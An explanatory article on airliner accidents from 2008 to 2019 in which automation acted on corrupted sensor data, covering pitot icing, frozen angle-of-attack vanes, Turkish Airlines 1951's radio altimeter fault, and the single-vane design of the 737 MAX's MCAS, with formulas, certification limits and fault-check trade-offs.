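# Automation acting on corrupted sensor data in airliner accidents, and what it implies for learned models

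## How an airliner measures speed and angle of attack, and how the data go wrong

Air data are an airliner's measurements of its airspeed, Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound), pressure altitude, and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). They all come from small probes and vanes on the outside of the fuselage. Pilots once read the data on dials and moved the controls themselves. In a modern airliner, computers also use the data to hold altitude, set engine thrust, limit how far a pilot can raise the nose, or move a tail surface without a pilot's command.

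Several airliner accidents between 2008 and 2019 began with wrong measurements. In some, computers moved the controls in response to a false value. In Air France 447, the computers rejected the airspeed data, and the crew had to fly by hand with fewer protections than usual. Designers had built defences against faulty sensors, and the accidents showed the limits of those defences. Learned models, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing as rules, have the same problem because they also compute an output from whatever numbers they receive.

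### Speed from two pressures

An airliner derives its speed through the air from two pressures. A pitot probe, a forward-facing tube, brings the oncoming air to rest and so measures total pressure (Pt). Sensors on the side of the fuselage measure static pressure (Ps), the pressure of the air without the effect of motion. The faster the aeroplane flies, the more Pt exceeds Ps. Below the speed of sound, the ratio of the two fixes the Mach number M:

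Pt / Ps = (1 + 0.2 M²)^3.5, and therefore M = √( 5 [ (Pt / Ps)^(2/7) − 1 ] )

Calibrated airspeed (CAS), the speed that pilots and control systems mostly work with, depends on the difference between the pressures:

CAS = a₀ √( 5 [ ((Pt − Ps) / P₀ + 1)^(2/7) − 1 ] )

Here P₀ is standard sea-level pressure, 1013.25 hPa, and a₀ is the speed of sound at sea level, about 661.5 knots (kt). CAS is the speed at which an aeroplane at sea level would produce the same pressure difference. It is useful because the force of the air on the wing follows that difference more closely than true speed.

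Other measurements depend on the same two pressures. Static pressure gives altitude. Mach number and the reading from a temperature probe give the outside air temperature, which in turn gives the local speed of sound and the true airspeed. Comparing true airspeed with ground speed from the inertial sensors gives the wind.

A single blocked probe therefore corrupts several computed values. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the inquiry by France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, into the loss of Air France 447, gives an example. It takes an Airbus A330 flying at 35,000 ft and Mach 0.8 with a 30 kt headwind, and supposes that ice in the pitot probe lowers the computed Mach number to 0.3. CAS falls from 272 to 97 kt. By the formulas above, the pressure difference has fallen from about 125 hPa to about 15. The indicated altitude also drops, to about 34,700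 ft, although the static sensors still work. On this aircraft model, those sensors read slightly high in cruise and the computer applies a correction that depends on Mach number, so a false Mach number produces a false correction. The computed air temperature rises from −54 to −31 °C, true airspeed drops from 461 to 182 kt, and the computed wind changes from a headwind to a tailwind of 249 kt.

Above about 30,000 ft, ice crystals bounce off the outside of the probe without leaving a trace, but some enter the tube. An electric heater melts them and drain holes let the water out. When crystals arrive faster than the heater and drains can clear them, they build up and block the tube, and the measured total pressure falls towards static pressure. According to the BEA, such a blockage usually lasts one or two minutes, after which the reading recovers by itself. This can happen without any component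 failing, because that many crystals can exceed the conditions for which the probes were qualified. On Air France 447, the investigators found no malfunction in the computers that controlled probe heating.

### The vane, and why a wing stalls at an angle

Angle of attack has its own sensor, a small fin on a pivot at the side of the forward fuselage. The fin lines up with the passing air like a weathercock. A transducer on its shaft turns the fin's angle into an electrical signal, and software corrects for how the fuselage bends the airflow.

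The quantity matters because of how a wing loses lift. Lift equals ½ρV²S·CL, where ρ is air density, V true airspeed, S wing area and CL a coefficient that depends mainly on angle of attack. CL grows with the angle up to a critical value. Beyond that the air no longer follows the upper surface of the wing, CL drops, and the wing stalls. This can happen at any speed. A "stall speed" exists only for a given weight, air density and manoeuvre:

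Vstall = √( 2nW / (ρ S CLmax) )

W is the aircraft's weight, and n is the load factor, the lift the wing must produce divided by W. In a level turn at 60 degrees of bank, n is 2 and the stall speed is 41% higher than in straight and level flight. Airspeed alone therefore does not show how close a wing is to stalling.

On an A330 cruising at Mach 0.8, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the stall warning, according to BEA. That margin corresponds to roughly 40 kt of airspeed. One degree corresponds to about 25 kt in cruise but only 5 kt at take-off or on approach. The warning threshold also changes with Mach number. It is constant up to about Mach 0.3, falls almost linearly until about Mach 0.75, and then falls faster. A timely stall warning therefore depends on an accurate Mach number as well as an accurate angle-of-attack vane, because a falsely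 low Mach number raises the threshold and delays the warning. To reduce this risk, the A330 uses the highest of the valid Mach values, which helps as long as at least one of them is right.

### From the probe to the controls

On the A330, an air data module converts the pressure from the captain's pitot probe to an electrical signal and sends it to a computer called an air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU). One part of the ADIRU, the air data reference (ADR), calculates CAS, Mach number and altitude and passes on the angle of attack. The inertial part supplies attitude and ground speed.

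Many systems use the output. Three primary and two secondary flight control computers turn the pilots' sidestick movements into positions for the control surfaces, and in normal operation they keep the angle of attack below the stall. Two other computers run the autopilot and the automatic thrust. The cockpit displays show the speed and altitude but not the angle of attack. A flight warning computer sounds the stall warning when the highest valid angle of attack passes the threshold. Using the highest value protects against a vane stuck at a low angle, but a single vane stuck at a high angle can cause a false alarm. Engine control, the transponder, the ground proximity warning, and the slats and flaps also use the speed data.

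The A330 has three copies of this measuring chain. The captain's probes supply ADR 1, the first officer's probes supply ADR 2, and the standby probes supply ADR 3. Each group of probes has its own computer to control the heating. The standby instrument in the cockpit uses the same pressure probes as ADR 3, so it is not an independent fourth source.

With one sensor, a computer has nothing to compare a reading with. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which of them is wrong. With three, two that agree can outvote the third, so the aeroplane keeps a usable value after one failure. *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016) notes that monitoring of three redundant sensors can deal with only a single fault. Some airliners also have fewer than three of a given sensor; the Boeing 737, for example, has two angle-of-attack vanes.

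### How a value can be wrong

A corrupted input is a value that does not match the physical quantity it is meant to measure. Researchers who test fault-detection methods commonly write the measurement as the sum of the true value, noise and a fault term, f(t), whose shape depends on the type of fault.

The simplest fault is an offset, a constant error such as a misaligned vane would give. *Augmented Imagefication* (2022), a study of a neural network trained to detect air data faults, adds errors of 5 to 10 degrees to recorded angles of attack. The margin in cruise is 1.5 degrees, so errors of this size can hide a stall or falsely indicate one. In a slow drift, the error grows in small steps, none of which looks abnormal by itself. The literature uses these names inconsistently. *Augmented Imagefication* applies "drift" both to a constant bias on a vane and to a pitot blockage that removes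 50 to 100% of the airspeed. The 64% loss in BEA's worked example falls within that range.

A frozen value is hard to detect. A vane that sticks keeps reporting the angle at which it stuck, so its error is the difference between that angle and the present one. In steady cruise that difference is close to zero. *Measuring the Angle of Attack* (2024) describes how the fault can go unnoticed over a long stretch of flight and then, when the aeroplane changes speed or altitude, leave it without working protection against high angles of attack, with no sign of this to the crew.

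Data can also be missing because a sensor or connection has failed, which leaves the receiving computer with no value rather than a wrong one. Other faults, such as oscillation and runaway, distort the signal over time. *Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation for robust air data sensor fault* (2016) includes both in its test cases, along with jamming and bias.

Spikes are brief, large errors between stretches of good data. On 7 October 2008, one of the three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) on a Qantas A330 began sending spikes on all its flight parameters. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the aeroplane nose-down. An ADIRU sends each value with a label that identifies the parameter. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, attributes many of the spikes to the unit intermittently pairing the value of one parameter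 with the label for another. Such a fault can produce false data even when every measurement is correct. For example, if a correct altitude is labelled as angle of attack, the computers receive a false angle of attack. The investigators could not establish what triggered the fault.

A unit that sends data to other computers can attach a validity flag, which indicates whether to use each value. When the Qantas unit failed, it flagged its inertial data as invalid and generated a fault message, but it sent false airspeeds and angles of attack as valid data, with no relevant message to the crew. A receiving computer can discard a value flagged as invalid without further analysis, but it can detect a wrong value sent as valid only from the value itself.

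Any of these faults can affect several sensors at once. Before an A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed near Perpignan in 2008, workers had rinsed dust off it without properly shielding the angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered at least two of the three sensors and froze during the flight, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the official report. When two frozen sensors agree, the healthy third one appears to be faulty. The crew did not know of the blockage and lost control during low-speed checks at a fairly low altitude.

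The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set up a research project on this problem, noting that in recent incidents common causes affected two or more air data parameters in ways the existing checks missed. The benchmark in *Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation for robust air data sensor fault* always assumes simultaneous faults in two of three sensors. It also doesn't allow the detection method to use any other air data as a reference, because those data are probably unreliable by then too.

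### How often a failure may happen

Certification rules limit how often a failure may occur according to how serious its consequences are. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has applied such criteria since 1970. The current version, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect on 26 September 2024 and states the limits in words. An accompanying circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the numbers as guidelines.

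| Severity | Effect | Limit in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
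| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the event in the entire service life of all aeroplanes of the type. In addition, no single failure may lead to a catastrophic failure, however low its calculated probability.

Whether the design involved in the Qantas accident met the safety limit depended on how severe its effect was judged to be. The accident was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340 in which this design limitation changed the flight path. That gives a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, a rough estimate because it rests on a single case. The ATSB considered a worse outcome very unlikely, classed the effect as hazardous and concluded that the design was within the permitted range. If the effect had been classed as catastrophic,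 the rate would have been about 36 times the limit for that category.

Redundancy is the usual way to reach failure probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, but the arithmetic works only if failures are independent. If, for illustration, a pitot probe failed once in 10,000 hours, three independent probes would all fail in the same hour with a probability of 10⁻¹². But a cloud of ice crystals reaches all three probes within moments, so the relevant probability is that of meeting the cloud. Under the FAA's circular, any set of failures counts as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its examples of common causes include events outside the aeroplane and sensors that feed several systems. However, manufacturers have to consider weather only up to the severity established by certification standards and precedent, which leaves out ice crystals beyond the probes' qualification conditions.

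The 2024 rule is stricter than earlier rules about latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur. A stuck vane is a latent failure for as long as its reading happens to look right. Manufacturers must eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical. Some latent failures could last for more than one flight and would be catastrophic in combination with a particular active failure. For each active failure, the probabilities of these latent failures may add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

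### The accidents

Seven occurrences between 2008 and 2019 tested these defences. Five involved angle of attack and one involved airspeed. In the seventh, the crash of Turkish Airlines 1951, the error was in height above the ground, which a radio altimeter measures by reflecting radio waves off the surface. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, without a pilot's command. The 2014 incident ended without harm because it began at cruising altitude, where there was room to recover. The aircraft lost about 4,000 ft, according to Munro (2022) in *Airbus AoA*.

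| Date | Flight and aircraft | Wrong quantity | What the automation did | Deaths or injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2008 | Qantas 72, Airbus A330 | Angle of attack: spikes from one ADIRU | Pitched the nose down twice | No deaths; injuries to at least 119 people, 12 of them serious |
| 27 November 2008 | XL Airways Germany 888T, Airbus A320 | Angle of attack: at least two of three sensors frozen | Failed to limit the angle of attack as the crew slowed down | 7 deaths |
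| 25 February 2009 | Turkish Airlines 1951, Boeing 737-800 | Height above ground: false reading from one radio altimeter | Reduced thrust to idle during the approach | 9 deaths |
| 1 June 2009 | Air France 447, Airbus A330 | Airspeed: pitot probes blocked, probably by ice crystals | Disconnected the autopilot and changed to a control law with fewer protections | 228 deaths |
| 5 November 2014 | Lufthansa 1829, Airbus A321 | Angle of attack: two of three vanes frozen | Pitched the nose down against the pilots' commands | None |
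| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, Boeing 737 MAX 8 | Angle of attack: one vane reading too high | MCAS repeatedly moved the stabiliser nose-down | 189 deaths |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, Boeing 737 MAX 8 | Angle of attack: one vane reading too high | MCAS repeatedly moved the stabiliser nose-down | 157 deaths |

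## Validity flags and range checks on a single source

A receiving computer can check a measurement using only the source that produced it. It can read the source's validity flag and test whether the value behaves as a real speed, angle or height would. These checks take little computation and work even when an aeroplane has only one sensor of that type. But they can miss large errors, as on Turkish Airlines 1951, where a height that was wrong by almost 2,000 ft still counted as usable.

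### Four checks and what they miss

On the Boeing 737-800, the radio altimeter computer sends each height over a data bus with one of three validity labels, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). "Normal" means the computer has found no fault. "Fail warn" means it has found one, and a warning appears on the pilot's display. "Non computed data" means the equipment works but the returning signal is too weak to use, as happens on every flight once the aeroplane climbs out of the altimeter's range. Receiving systems should use only heights labelled "normal".

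The receiver can run the other three checks itself. For a value x at time t, they are:

- Range: x_min ≤ x(t) ≤ x_max
- Rate of change: |x(t) − x(t − Δt)| ≤ r Δt, where r is the fastest change that the designer considers possible
- Frozen value: over the last T seconds, the highest reading minus the lowest must be at least ε, a small amount that a live sensor would exceed

| Check | Faults it catches | Faults it passes |
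|---|---|---|
| Validity flag | Lost signals and internal failures that the sender can detect | Anything the sender's own tests do not cover |
| Range | Runaway signals, large spikes | Any wrong value inside the range, including most offsets and stuck sensors |
| Rate of change | Spikes, sudden jumps, fast oscillation | Constant offsets, slow drift, stuck sensors |
| Frozen value | Stuck sensors, if the true quantity is changing | Any fault in which the reading keeps moving |

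A misaligned vane that always reads 5 degrees too high passes all four checks, because its readings stay in range, change at a natural rate and never freeze, and the electronics that send them are healthy. Failing electronics can also mark bad data as valid, as happened with the spikes on Qantas 72.

### A landing at 2,000 ft

The 737-800 has a left and a right radio altimeter. Its autothrottle, the computer that sets engine thrust, normally takes height from the left one. Just before touchdown, the autothrottle enters a mode called "retard flare" and pulls the thrust levers back to idle. It enters this mode only if radio height is below 27 ft, the flaps are beyond 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is in a speed-holding mode, and the aeroplane is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to one.

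The left altimeter had given wrong readings since shortly after take-off from Istanbul. During the descent, at more than 8,000 ft, the landing gear warning sounded because it used the same false height and the gear was not down. The captain remarked "radio altimeter". By the time the aeroplane levelled off at 2,000 ft and the crew extended the flaps to 15 degrees, the captain's display showed −8 ft. The first officer's display, which took its data from the right altimeter, was correct.

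Air traffic control had brought the aeroplane in close to the runway, so it approached the descent path from above. The crew selected a steady rate of descent to get down to the path. The aeroplane was no longer holding an altitude, which met the last condition for retard flare. The thrust levers moved to idle and the word RETARD appeared on both pilots' displays.

Idle thrust looked right at first because the aeroplane had to lose both height and speed. The right-hand autopilot, supplied with the correct height, then followed the descent path. Idle thrust could not hold the speed, so the autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain lift. Speed fell below the selected 144 kt at about 750 ft. The stall warning came 24 seconds later, at about 460 ft. Someone pushed the thrust levers a little more than halfway forward, and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled them back. Full thrust followed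 nine seconds after the warning began. By then the wing had stalled with about 400 to 450 ft left, and Boeing's test flights indicated that recovery needed 500 to 800 ft.

### Why −8 ft counted as usable

A radio altimeter measures height by timing the earliest reflection of its signal. Engineers calibrate it to read zero when the main wheels touch the runway, while its antennas are still above the surface. A signal path shorter than the one at touchdown gives a negative height. Readings of −2 to −6 ft are normal once the nose wheel is also down.

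The altimeter's manufacturer suggested that −8 ft came from "direct coupling", where the signal passes from the transmitting antenna to the receiving one without reaching the ground. This would explain why the computer detected no fault, because it had still received and timed a signal. In one test, investigators reduced the insulation between installed antennas until the altimeter read −8 ft, and the computer labelled the reading "normal". But when tools held near the antennas briefly produced −6 and −8 ft, it labelled the readings "non computed data". The Dutch Safety Board found no single root cause, and the left computer passed its self-test after the crash.

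The flight recorder did not store the label, so "normal" is a strong inference. When investigators fed false heights to an autothrottle of the same type, it entered retard flare if the label was "normal" but did not respond if the label was "non computed data". At least some of the negative heights on the accident flight must therefore have carried the label "normal".

The altimeter's range would not have excluded the −8 ft reading either. The pilots' displays show heights from −20 to 2,500 ft, and −8 ft is within the system's design range, although it never occurs in reality. A lower limit of −7 ft would have rejected that reading but accepted the readings in two cases of the same premature thrust reduction later in 2009, −7 ft at Sydney and −5 ft at Schiphol. A stricter rule could reject every negative height in flight if the computer had data from another sensor showing that the aeroplane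 was airborne. Even then, a false reading of 10 ft would pass and would be low enough to trigger retard flare.

A rate check looks more promising. Reuters' *Altimeter triggered Turkish crash, says Dutch safety board* reports the Board's chairman as saying that the altimeter showed −8 ft when the aeroplane was at 1,950 ft. The distance to the nearest ground cannot shrink faster than the aeroplane moves, which is about 295 ft per second at 175 kt. A jump of 1,958 ft between successive readings far exceeds that limit.

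A rate-of-change check can miss a false reading in two ways. When an altimeter comes back into range, there is no recent good reading to compare with its first value, so a false one passes. And once the reading has settled at −8 ft, the measured rate is zero, so later values pass too. To keep rejecting them, the software would have to record the earlier jump, and it would then need a rule for when to accept the altimeter's readings again.

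A frozen-value check might also have worked, if the reading stayed at −8 ft. The captain's display showed −8 ft more than 30 seconds before the thrust dropped, which was long enough for a ten-second test. But a correct radio height also stays constant when an aeroplane is parked or flying level over calm water. Ten seconds is also too long near the ground. At Sydney the reading went wrong at about 150 ft, and an aeroplane on a normal approach descends roughly 120 ft in ten seconds.

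### The price of a tighter limit

Tightening a limit can reject correct readings, because rare but real conditions produce values that look like faults. The angle-of-attack example here uses illustrative limits and assumed false values.

| Check | False value | True value | Tight limit | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Vane stuck at 18° | 22°, during a stall | 15°: rejects both | 25°: accepts both |
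| Change between readings | Sudden error of 5° | 6°, in a sharp gust | 4°: rejects both | 7°: accepts both |

Turkish Airlines 1951 reached an angle of attack of 22 degrees, according to the Dutch Safety Board. The wing produces the most lift at about 20 degrees. At 140 kt (236 ft per second), an upward gust of 25 ft per second tilts the oncoming air by arctan(25/236), or about 6 degrees.

In both rows the true value is more extreme than the false one, so any single limit that rejects the false value also rejects the true one. The tight range limit would also discard the angle of attack during a stall, when the crew most needs a warning based on it. On Air France 447, a rule that treats angle of attack as invalid when measured airspeed is below 60 kt had much the same effect.

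To choose between these errors, a designer needs to know the consequences of each. A tight limit does little harm if rejecting a radio height reading only delays an automatic thrust reduction, but it can be dangerous if rejecting an angle-of-attack reading silences the stall warning.

### Why the correct altimeter did not help

The right altimeter was working throughout, and the autothrottle could use it, but would switch to it only if the left altimeter's label was "fail warn". The backup therefore depended on the flag that had failed. A second sensor used this way gives no protection when a fault in the first goes undetected, as it did here.

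This arrangement came from the original 737, whose design gave priority to the captain's instruments on the left. The 737-800's manuals did not explain it. They said that with the right autopilot engaged, the right flight control computer used the right altimeter, so a crew could reasonably conclude that a fault on the left did not matter. A third pilot, on board to observe a training flight, told the captain about the altimeter failure more than a minute before the stall warning, but nothing in the crew's manuals connected that failure with the thrust levers. Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), written for the Board, treats the accident as an "automation surprise".

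The crew could still have seen the falling speed, and the Dutch Safety Board lists their failure to monitor it among the causes. It also faults them for continuing an approach that was not stable at 1,000 ft, although company rules required them to abandon it.

### How often it had happened before

The fault was common. Turkish Airlines had complained to Boeing about it since 2001, and other airlines had it too. Between January 2008 and February 2009, the airline's 52 aircraft of this model had 235 reported radio altimeter faults, 16 of them on the aeroplane that crashed. Pilots reported only a small fraction of the faults that occurred. Recorded data from that aeroplane show 148 cases of erroneous height in 1,143 flights over ten months, about one for every eight flights.

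Boeing's estimates for 2008 give a rough measure of how well the flags worked across the newer generation of 737s. In about 2,075 incidents, the display showed a fault message or the altimeter did not work at all. In another 456, one altimeter gave a wrong height with no warning, so the flag missed about 18% of the failures. The fleet flew 7.98 million hours that year, or about 17,500 flight hours for each unflagged wrong height, a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

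Most of those errors had no noticeable effect. Boeing received only two reports of an unwanted retard flare in 2008. That count is surely too low, because the accident aeroplane had two such events on the two days before the crash, at London Heathrow and Damascus, and neither crew recorded the event in the technical log. At Damascus the mode stayed active for 94 seconds and the speed fell 16 kt below the selected value.

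In 2004 a Boeing safety board had reviewed two earlier cases, in which aircraft at 2,100 and 1,200 ft had readings of −7 and −8 ft, and concluded that there was no safety problem. Boeing reasoned that such an error was very unlikely below 500 ft, but three of four similar incidents later in 2009 began at about 150 ft. Boeing also reasoned that pilots had enough indications to intervene in time. The four incidents give this some support, since the pilots took over the thrust levers within ten seconds and lost no more than 4 kt. However, those crews were on stable approaches, where an unexpected move to idle is easier to notice.

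### The comparison in later software

Boeing began fitting a different autothrottle, made by Rockwell Collins, in 2003. From 2006, new aircraft came with software that compares the two radio heights and allows retard flare only if they differ by no more than 20 ft. This software would have blocked the mode when the left altimeter read −8 ft and the right read 1,950 ft. If the left reading stayed at −8 ft throughout the descent, the mode would become available once the right altimeter read 12 ft, when the aeroplane was about to land. The software does not need to identify the faulty altimeter, because a disagreement of more than 20 ft is enough reason to block the mode.

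About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, had an autothrottle made by Smiths that could not run the new software. No authority had required the comparison. After the accident, Boeing said it would look into adding the comparison to the older autothrottle.

The investigators' bench tests also exposed gaps in the newer system. The comparison acts only on entry to retard flare, so it cannot end the mode once it has begun. In one test with both autopilots engaged, a flight control computer issued its own flare command and the autothrottle followed it into retard flare, although the two heights disagreed. The Rockwell Collins software also accepted heights labelled "non computed data", contrary to its design, so the autothrottle would reduce thrust even if the altimeter correctly labelled the height as unusable. The Dutch Safety Board called this an unsafe condition.

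## MCAS as first certified: one vane with authority over the stabiliser

MCAS, an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX, could move the stabiliser, which sets the whole aeroplane's balance in pitch. It took angle of attack from a single vane, much as an automatic function on the older 737 that crashed near Schiphol relied on one sensor. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, the vane gave a false angle and MCAS moved the stabiliser.

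### What MCAS was for and how it acted

At high angles of attack with the flaps retracted, the 737 MAX tended to pitch up, which could bring it closer to a stall. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser nose-down. It also made the control column progressively heavier as the pilot pulled, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on Lion Air 610 by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

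MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on Mach number. The software calculated the size of the nose-down stabiliser movement from the angle of attack and the Mach number. Once the angle fell below a reset threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back to where it had been.

Both of the aeroplane's flight control computers contained MCAS, but only one ran it on any given flight. The left computer ran it when the aircraft was first powered up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. Each computer received angle of attack only from the vane on its own side. Inside each vane unit, two electrical sensors measure the vane's rotation separately, one for the air data computer and one for the stall warning computer. This helps to detect an electrical fault, but both sensors can be wrong if the unit is misaligned.

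On other 737s, pulling the control column back stops any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this feature whenever MCAS was active. Pilots could still stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, or cut power to the stabiliser motor with two switches beside the thrust levers.

Using the trim switches also reset MCAS. If the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds later, MCAS gave another nose-down command. Boeing assumed that pilots would trim until the aeroplane was back in balance, but a trim input of any length reset MCAS (FAA, 2020).

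The stabiliser can travel through 17.1 degrees. In Boeing's 2012 safety assessment, MCAS could move it by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to improve stall behaviour at low Mach numbers. The limit became 2.5 degrees at low Mach, decreasing to 0.65 degrees at high Mach.

These limits applied to each command, not to the total. If the stabiliser starts at s₀, and the crew trims back pᵢ after MCAS command mᵢ, its position after n cycles is:

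sₙ = s₀ − Σ (mᵢ − pᵢ)

If each correction undoes only part of an MCAS command, the error accumulates. From a setting of 5.6 units, with negligible corrections, the stabiliser would reach the nose-down stop on the third full command of 2.5 degrees, or on the tenth if each command were 0.6 degrees. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an article on a specialist blog, describes the result as unlimited authority in a malfunction.

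### Lion Air 610: a constant error of 21 degrees

The aircraft had arrived in Denpasar with a different vane fault. A break in the wiring of its left angle-of-attack sensor came and went with temperature. The computers detected the fault and marked the captain's speed and altitude as invalid, so the display showed warning flags instead of numbers. An engineer replaced the sensor on 28 October 2018.

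The replacement sensor gave a steady signal, but an earlier repair had left it miscalibrated, so its angle read about 21 degrees too high. The computers could detect the original sensor's fault, but they accepted the replacement's readings as good data. The manual required a test after installation, and a later trial by Boeing and US investigators showed that this test could reveal an error of that size. The Denpasar engineer did not record the readings, and KNKT could not establish that the engineer had carried out the test successfully.

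The next flight, to Jakarta, had the same error. Its crew got a stall warning and unwanted nose-down trim, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The captain reported the speed and altitude disagreements but not the stall warning or the use of the switches, so neither the mechanics in Jakarta nor the next crew knew about them.

On the accident flight the following morning, the flight recorder shows the 21-degree difference between the vanes from the take-off roll until the recording ended. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose wheel left the runway. The false angle also affected the captain's speed and altitude readings, because the air data computer uses angle of attack to calculate them. Shortly after take-off, the captain's display showed 164 kt and the first officer's showed 173 kt.

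Other data on board contradicted the left vane. About two minutes after lift-off, it read 18 degrees while the right one read −3. A few seconds later the nose was 3 degrees above the horizon and the aeroplane was climbing at about 1,500 ft per minute, with a ground speed of about 322 kt. Those figures imply a climb angle of about 2.6 degrees and therefore an angle of attack of about half a degree. Wind and bank could change that estimate slightly but not enough to explain 18 degrees. Meanwhile, the bands marking too-low and too-high speeds had met on the captain's speed scale, so it showed no safe speed, but the first officer's display still showed a normal range.

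The aeroplane's computers already compared data from the left and right sensors. An "IAS DISAGREE" message appeared when the two airspeeds differed by more than 5 kt for five seconds, and it stayed on throughout the flight. An "AOA DISAGREE" message should also have appeared when the two vanes differed by at least 10 degrees for ten seconds, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. Only about 20% of airlines had bought that display, and Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing had found the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020. Even a working message would only have informed the pilots, because MCAS did not use the comparison.

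MCAS could not act while the flaps were out. As soon as they were fully retracted, automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about ten seconds, and the aeroplane began to descend. The crew extended the flaps again and regained control, but later retracted them. MCAS then acted 21 times in just over five minutes while the captain was flying. The recorded durations add up to about 95 seconds of nose-down trim by MCAS and about 120 seconds of nose-up trim by the crew. With the flaps up, the pilots' switches moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. The captain still kept the stabiliser mostly between 4.5 and 6.3 units and the aeroplane near 5,000 ft.

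The first officer spent much of this time searching for and reading the unreliable airspeed checklist. The captain then handed over control without mentioning the repeated trimming. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the stabiliser moved almost to its limit within a minute.

| Time (UTC) | Trim command | Recorded position afterwards (units) | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
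| 23:31:00 | Automatic, nose-down for 8 seconds | 3.4 | – |
| 23:31:08 | First officer, nose-up for 1 second | 3.5 | – |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS, nose-down for 3 seconds, then first officer, nose-up for 1 second | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 23:31:19 | First officer, nose-up for 4 seconds | 3.4 | – |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS, nose-down for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 23:31:36 | First officer, nose-up for 2 seconds | 1.3 | – |
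| 23:31:43 | MCAS, nose-down for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |

The certification rules allow a pull of at most 75 lb in pitch-control tests, and only for a short time with both hands. The first officer trimmed nose-up for two more seconds, but by then the aeroplane was descending at more than 10,000 ft per minute. MCAS was active again when the recording stopped.

### Ethiopian 302: an impossible angle

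The vane fault on Ethiopian 302 appeared after take-off, when the two recorded angles of attack separated ten seconds after the pilots raised the nose, according to Aviation Safety Network. The Flight Safety Foundation (2019), citing the preliminary investigation, reported that the left vane reached 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. The stick shaker started soon afterwards.

The Lion Air error was a constant offset, and a reading of 18 degrees can be real near a stall. On the Ethiopian flight, the left vane read 74.5 degrees just after takeoff, an angle of attack that an airliner cannot have at that point. Even a generous range check would have rejected that value, and a comparison with the right vane would have shown a difference of 59 degrees. The false angle still activated MCAS. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8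 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS in response to the erroneous angle.

### How Boeing justified a single vane

KNKT's account of the certification work allows the reasoning to be set out in steps:

1. An unwanted MCAS command up to the full authority would be a "major" failure, two classes below "catastrophic".
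2. The failure to assess was an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, whatever had caused it.
3. Pilots would notice the movement, hold the nose up with the column, trim away the extra force and follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure if the movement continued.
4. Raising the limit to 2.5 degrees did not change the class. Boeing rated the larger movement at low Mach only "minor". The more severe case was at high Mach, where the limit had barely changed.
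5. A "major" rating did not require a more rigorous analysis of what could cause the failure, so the reliance on one vane could stand.

The first premise to fail was the description of the failure in step 2. In the 2012 simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly and did not feed MCAS a false angle of attack. The test pilots therefore faced a moving trim wheel, a heavier column and a falling nose, but no stick shaker and no messages that the speeds and altitudes disagreed. On Lion Air 610, the same vane caused all of these effects, and the warnings pointed the crew towards an airspeed problem.

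AirlineRatings reports that Boeing also did not examine repeated false activations, and that it did not test the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator. The second claim is hard to reconcile with KNKT's account, in which Boeing evaluated a command to the maximum low-Mach authority in its simulator and rated it "minor".

The assumption about pilots was partly right. In the simulator, pilots could counter one full movement with the column alone, and Lion Air's captain dealt with 21 activations in a row. "Major" may have been a fair rating for a single command, but it did not fit repeated commands that could drive the stabiliser to its stop.

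The rating mattered because the rules did not allow a single failure to be catastrophic. If Boeing had assessed the whole series and classed it as catastrophic, it could not have justified using only one vane, however reliable. The Senate Commerce Committee's unsigned *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* argues that the original design broke several existing rules. One requires that the aircraft can keep flying safely after any single failure in the flight controls, without exceptional skill or strength from the pilots.

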